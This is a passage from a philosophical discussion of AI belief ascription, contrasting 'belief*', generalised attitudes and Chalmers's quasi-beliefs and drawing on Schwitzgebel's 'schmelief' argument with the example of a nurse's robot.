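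Belief\*, generalised attitudes and Chalmers's quasi-beliefs differ. Belief\* requires a system to draw obvious conclusions and keep to what it has said, so a thermostat doesn't have it, although the thermostat's states do count as generalised attitudes. Quasi-belief depends on behaviour, while finding generalised attitudes may require examining the system's internal mechanisms. A chatbot that keeps changing its answer about the periodic table might represent the right answer without having a belief\* about it.

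These terms are useful to someone who wants to predict what the nurse's robot will do, because they pick out questions she can answer by experiment, such as whether the robot will search elsewhere once it finds the drawer empty. She can't use them to find out whether the robot believes anything in the sense that requires experience, and they don't reduce disagreement about that sense.

Schwitzgebel's argument about "schmelief" makes it difficult to keep the two senses separate for long. People who work with robots could eventually want a word for what they and the robots share, just as we would want one for what we share with his aliens. Schwitzgebel expects something like this to happen. The asterisk is hard to pronounce, and he thinks people may forget it until "the robot believes the pills are in the drawer" seems literally true. Anyone who now denies this because the robot has no experiences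 would then have to ask directly whether it is conscious.
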